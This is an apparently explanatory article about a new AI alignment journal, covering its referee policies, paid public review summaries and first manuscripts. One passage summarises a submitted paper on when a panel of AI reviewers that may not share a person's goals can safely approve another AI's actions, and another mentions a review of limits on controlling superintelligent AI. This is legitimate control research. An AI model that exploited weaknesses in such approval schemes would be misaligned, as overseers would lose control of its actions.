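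These editors should be able to find competent referees for a paper on infra-Bayesianism, which most journals would struggle to do. But several of them also write on the forums, and a strict reviewer values peer review partly because the judges come from outside the authors' circle. To limit favouritism, editors will typically invite at most one referee the author suggested, and an adviser can act as an ombudsman. The journal also plans to publish referees' names by default when it accepts a paper, so readers can see how independent they were.

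Authors must post a manuscript on arXiv, PhilPapers or one of three other archives before they submit it to the journal. This could have been impossible for argumentative essays, because arXiv requires them to be peer reviewed first, so the journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate archive does not allow. Once the journal accepts such an essay, the author can submit it to arXiv with proof of acceptance, although arXiv does not promise to take everything that a journal has accepted.

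### Paid referees and published reviews

The founders think ordinary peer review wastes most of what referees learn, because readers find out only that a journal accepted the paper. They want one referee to write a public abstract for each accepted paper, alongside the authors' own. In it, the referee describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who would benefit from reading it. Authors don't have to agree with the abstract, and they can withdraw the paper if they object to the wording and cannot get it changed. The journal now calls this abstract a "review summary".

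They tried the idea in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on alignment, and also offered the referees money. The table compares the trial with one payment scheme they have proposed for the journal.

| | ODYSSEY trial | Proposed for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Double the standard rate |
| Each week before the four-week deadline | No bonus | $100 |
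| Writing the public abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Average cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

The ODYSSEY average assumes 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus one abstract. Under the proposed scheme, a referee who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and also wrote the abstract would earn

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

The trial does not show that payment improves reviews. When the founders described it, they had not yet paid the referees or asked participants what they thought. The first reports arrived promptly, but referees took longer to reply after the conference, so the conference deadline may have motivated them more than the money did. The founders had expected authors and referees to fight over the public abstracts, but they rarely did.

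The abstract for Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory shows how useful these abstracts could be to a literature reviewer. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Demski asked when such an agent would trust its own future decisions and so have no reason to rewrite itself. The formal framework draws on Garrabrant's finite factored sets, which also began on a forum.

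Daniel Herrmann, the referee who wrote the abstract, credits the paper with defining a fair decision problem, roughly one that can penalize an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Herrmann also warns that the theorems need strong assumptions, such as that copies of an agent can recognize one another and coordinate. Herrmann adds that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which a reviewer with no training in decision theory would be unlikely to notice. Because these warnings are part of the publication, a strict review can cite them, whereas Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory are available only on a blog.

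### The first submissions

The founders of the Alignment Journal originally expected to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began by inviting selected authors, then opened submissions to everyone on 22 October 2026. On that date the journal's homepage listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. The manuscripts needed nine referees in total and had three. The founders hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission, which will be difficult if recruiting referees stays this slow.

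One manuscript, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, is a good example of work that does not depend on any particular model. It asks when a person can safely let a panel of AI reviewers approve another AI's actions, even if none of the reviewers fully shares the person's goals. Let u₀ be what the person gains from a proposed action compared with a safe default, and let u₁ to uₘ be what the reviewers gain. Unanimous approval is safe if

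u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₘuₘ + r,

where none of the weights w is negative and r is never negative for any possible proposal. A reviewer approves only an action that does not make it worse off, so if they all approve, every term on the right is at least zero and the person does not lose. If the panel can go ahead despite k disapprovals, the same kind of formula must hold whichever k reviewers drop out. The manuscript proves that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

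Another submission, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, examines the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. arXiv's computer science section would normally ask for proof of peer review before accepting a review article, so the journal's exception could help this paper. The submission already has two of its three referees.

### What a strict review would gain

Because few people work on theory, a small number of publications could make a noticeable difference. Arb Research's 2025 list has 65 theory outputs. If a peer-review-only review included an illustrative 10% of them, it would cover six or seven. The journal could double that by publishing another six or seven theory papers a year, for roughly $20,000 in referees' fees.

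A new paper would still have to pass the review's other filters. The founders plan to give every article a DOI, which should help OpenAlex find it, but a new journal will have to wait before Scopus indexes it. Keyword queries could also exclude papers that the journal accepts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also under review, proves that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment, even if it acts partly at random. Its title, its abstract and the first five of its ten keywords include no term from the AI or safety groups in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query. Unless the other five keywords include a term from each group, the query would miss the paper even after publication. The other three manuscripts would match the query.

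The journal also lists manuscripts once they pass the editors' first screening, so readers can infer that a paper that disappears from the list without being published was rejected or withdrawn. A few years of these listings would help literature reviewers tell rejected theory from theory that nobody submitted.

### What would remain outside

The journal is unlikely to accept early ideas. After its first announcement, one researcher asked whether it would take speculative philosophy that was not yet clear even to its author, arguing that the most important questions in alignment lack settled concepts. A founder replied that the journal could review only subjects for which it had a good editor, and that even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new technical journal. The founder added that there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered. The journal's published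 scope includes moral philosophy, but an argument still has to be precise enough to be shown wrong, and many ideas spend years on a forum before they are that precise.

Short posts are also poorly suited to becoming papers. Cole Wyeth's correction to a proof in the preprint on the grain of truth problem was valuable to anyone using the theorem, but nobody would write a separate paper about it. The same is true of a two-paragraph comment that points out a counterexample.

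Longer criticism has a better chance of acceptance, because the editors say they want refutations. Schwarz's or William MacAskill's objections to functional decision theory might well meet the journal's standard if either philosopher rewrote them as a paper. But both had already made their case to the people they wanted to reach, and a critic gets less credit than a theorist for spending another 100 hours on presentation. The review summaries will preserve some criticism, but only of papers the journal accepts. Objections that lead to a rejection will stay confidential unless a referee decides to publish them.

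The backlog is too large for the journal to handle. Kirchner and colleagues put 988 items in their alignment foundations cluster in 2022. If only a tenth of those deserved publication, converting them at Rice's pace would take about 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and refereeing them would cost about $300,000. The journal has so far announced funding for its first year. Many of the authors have also moved on to other projects, and a 2019 post might no longer be the most valuable thing to read, even if later researchers built on it.
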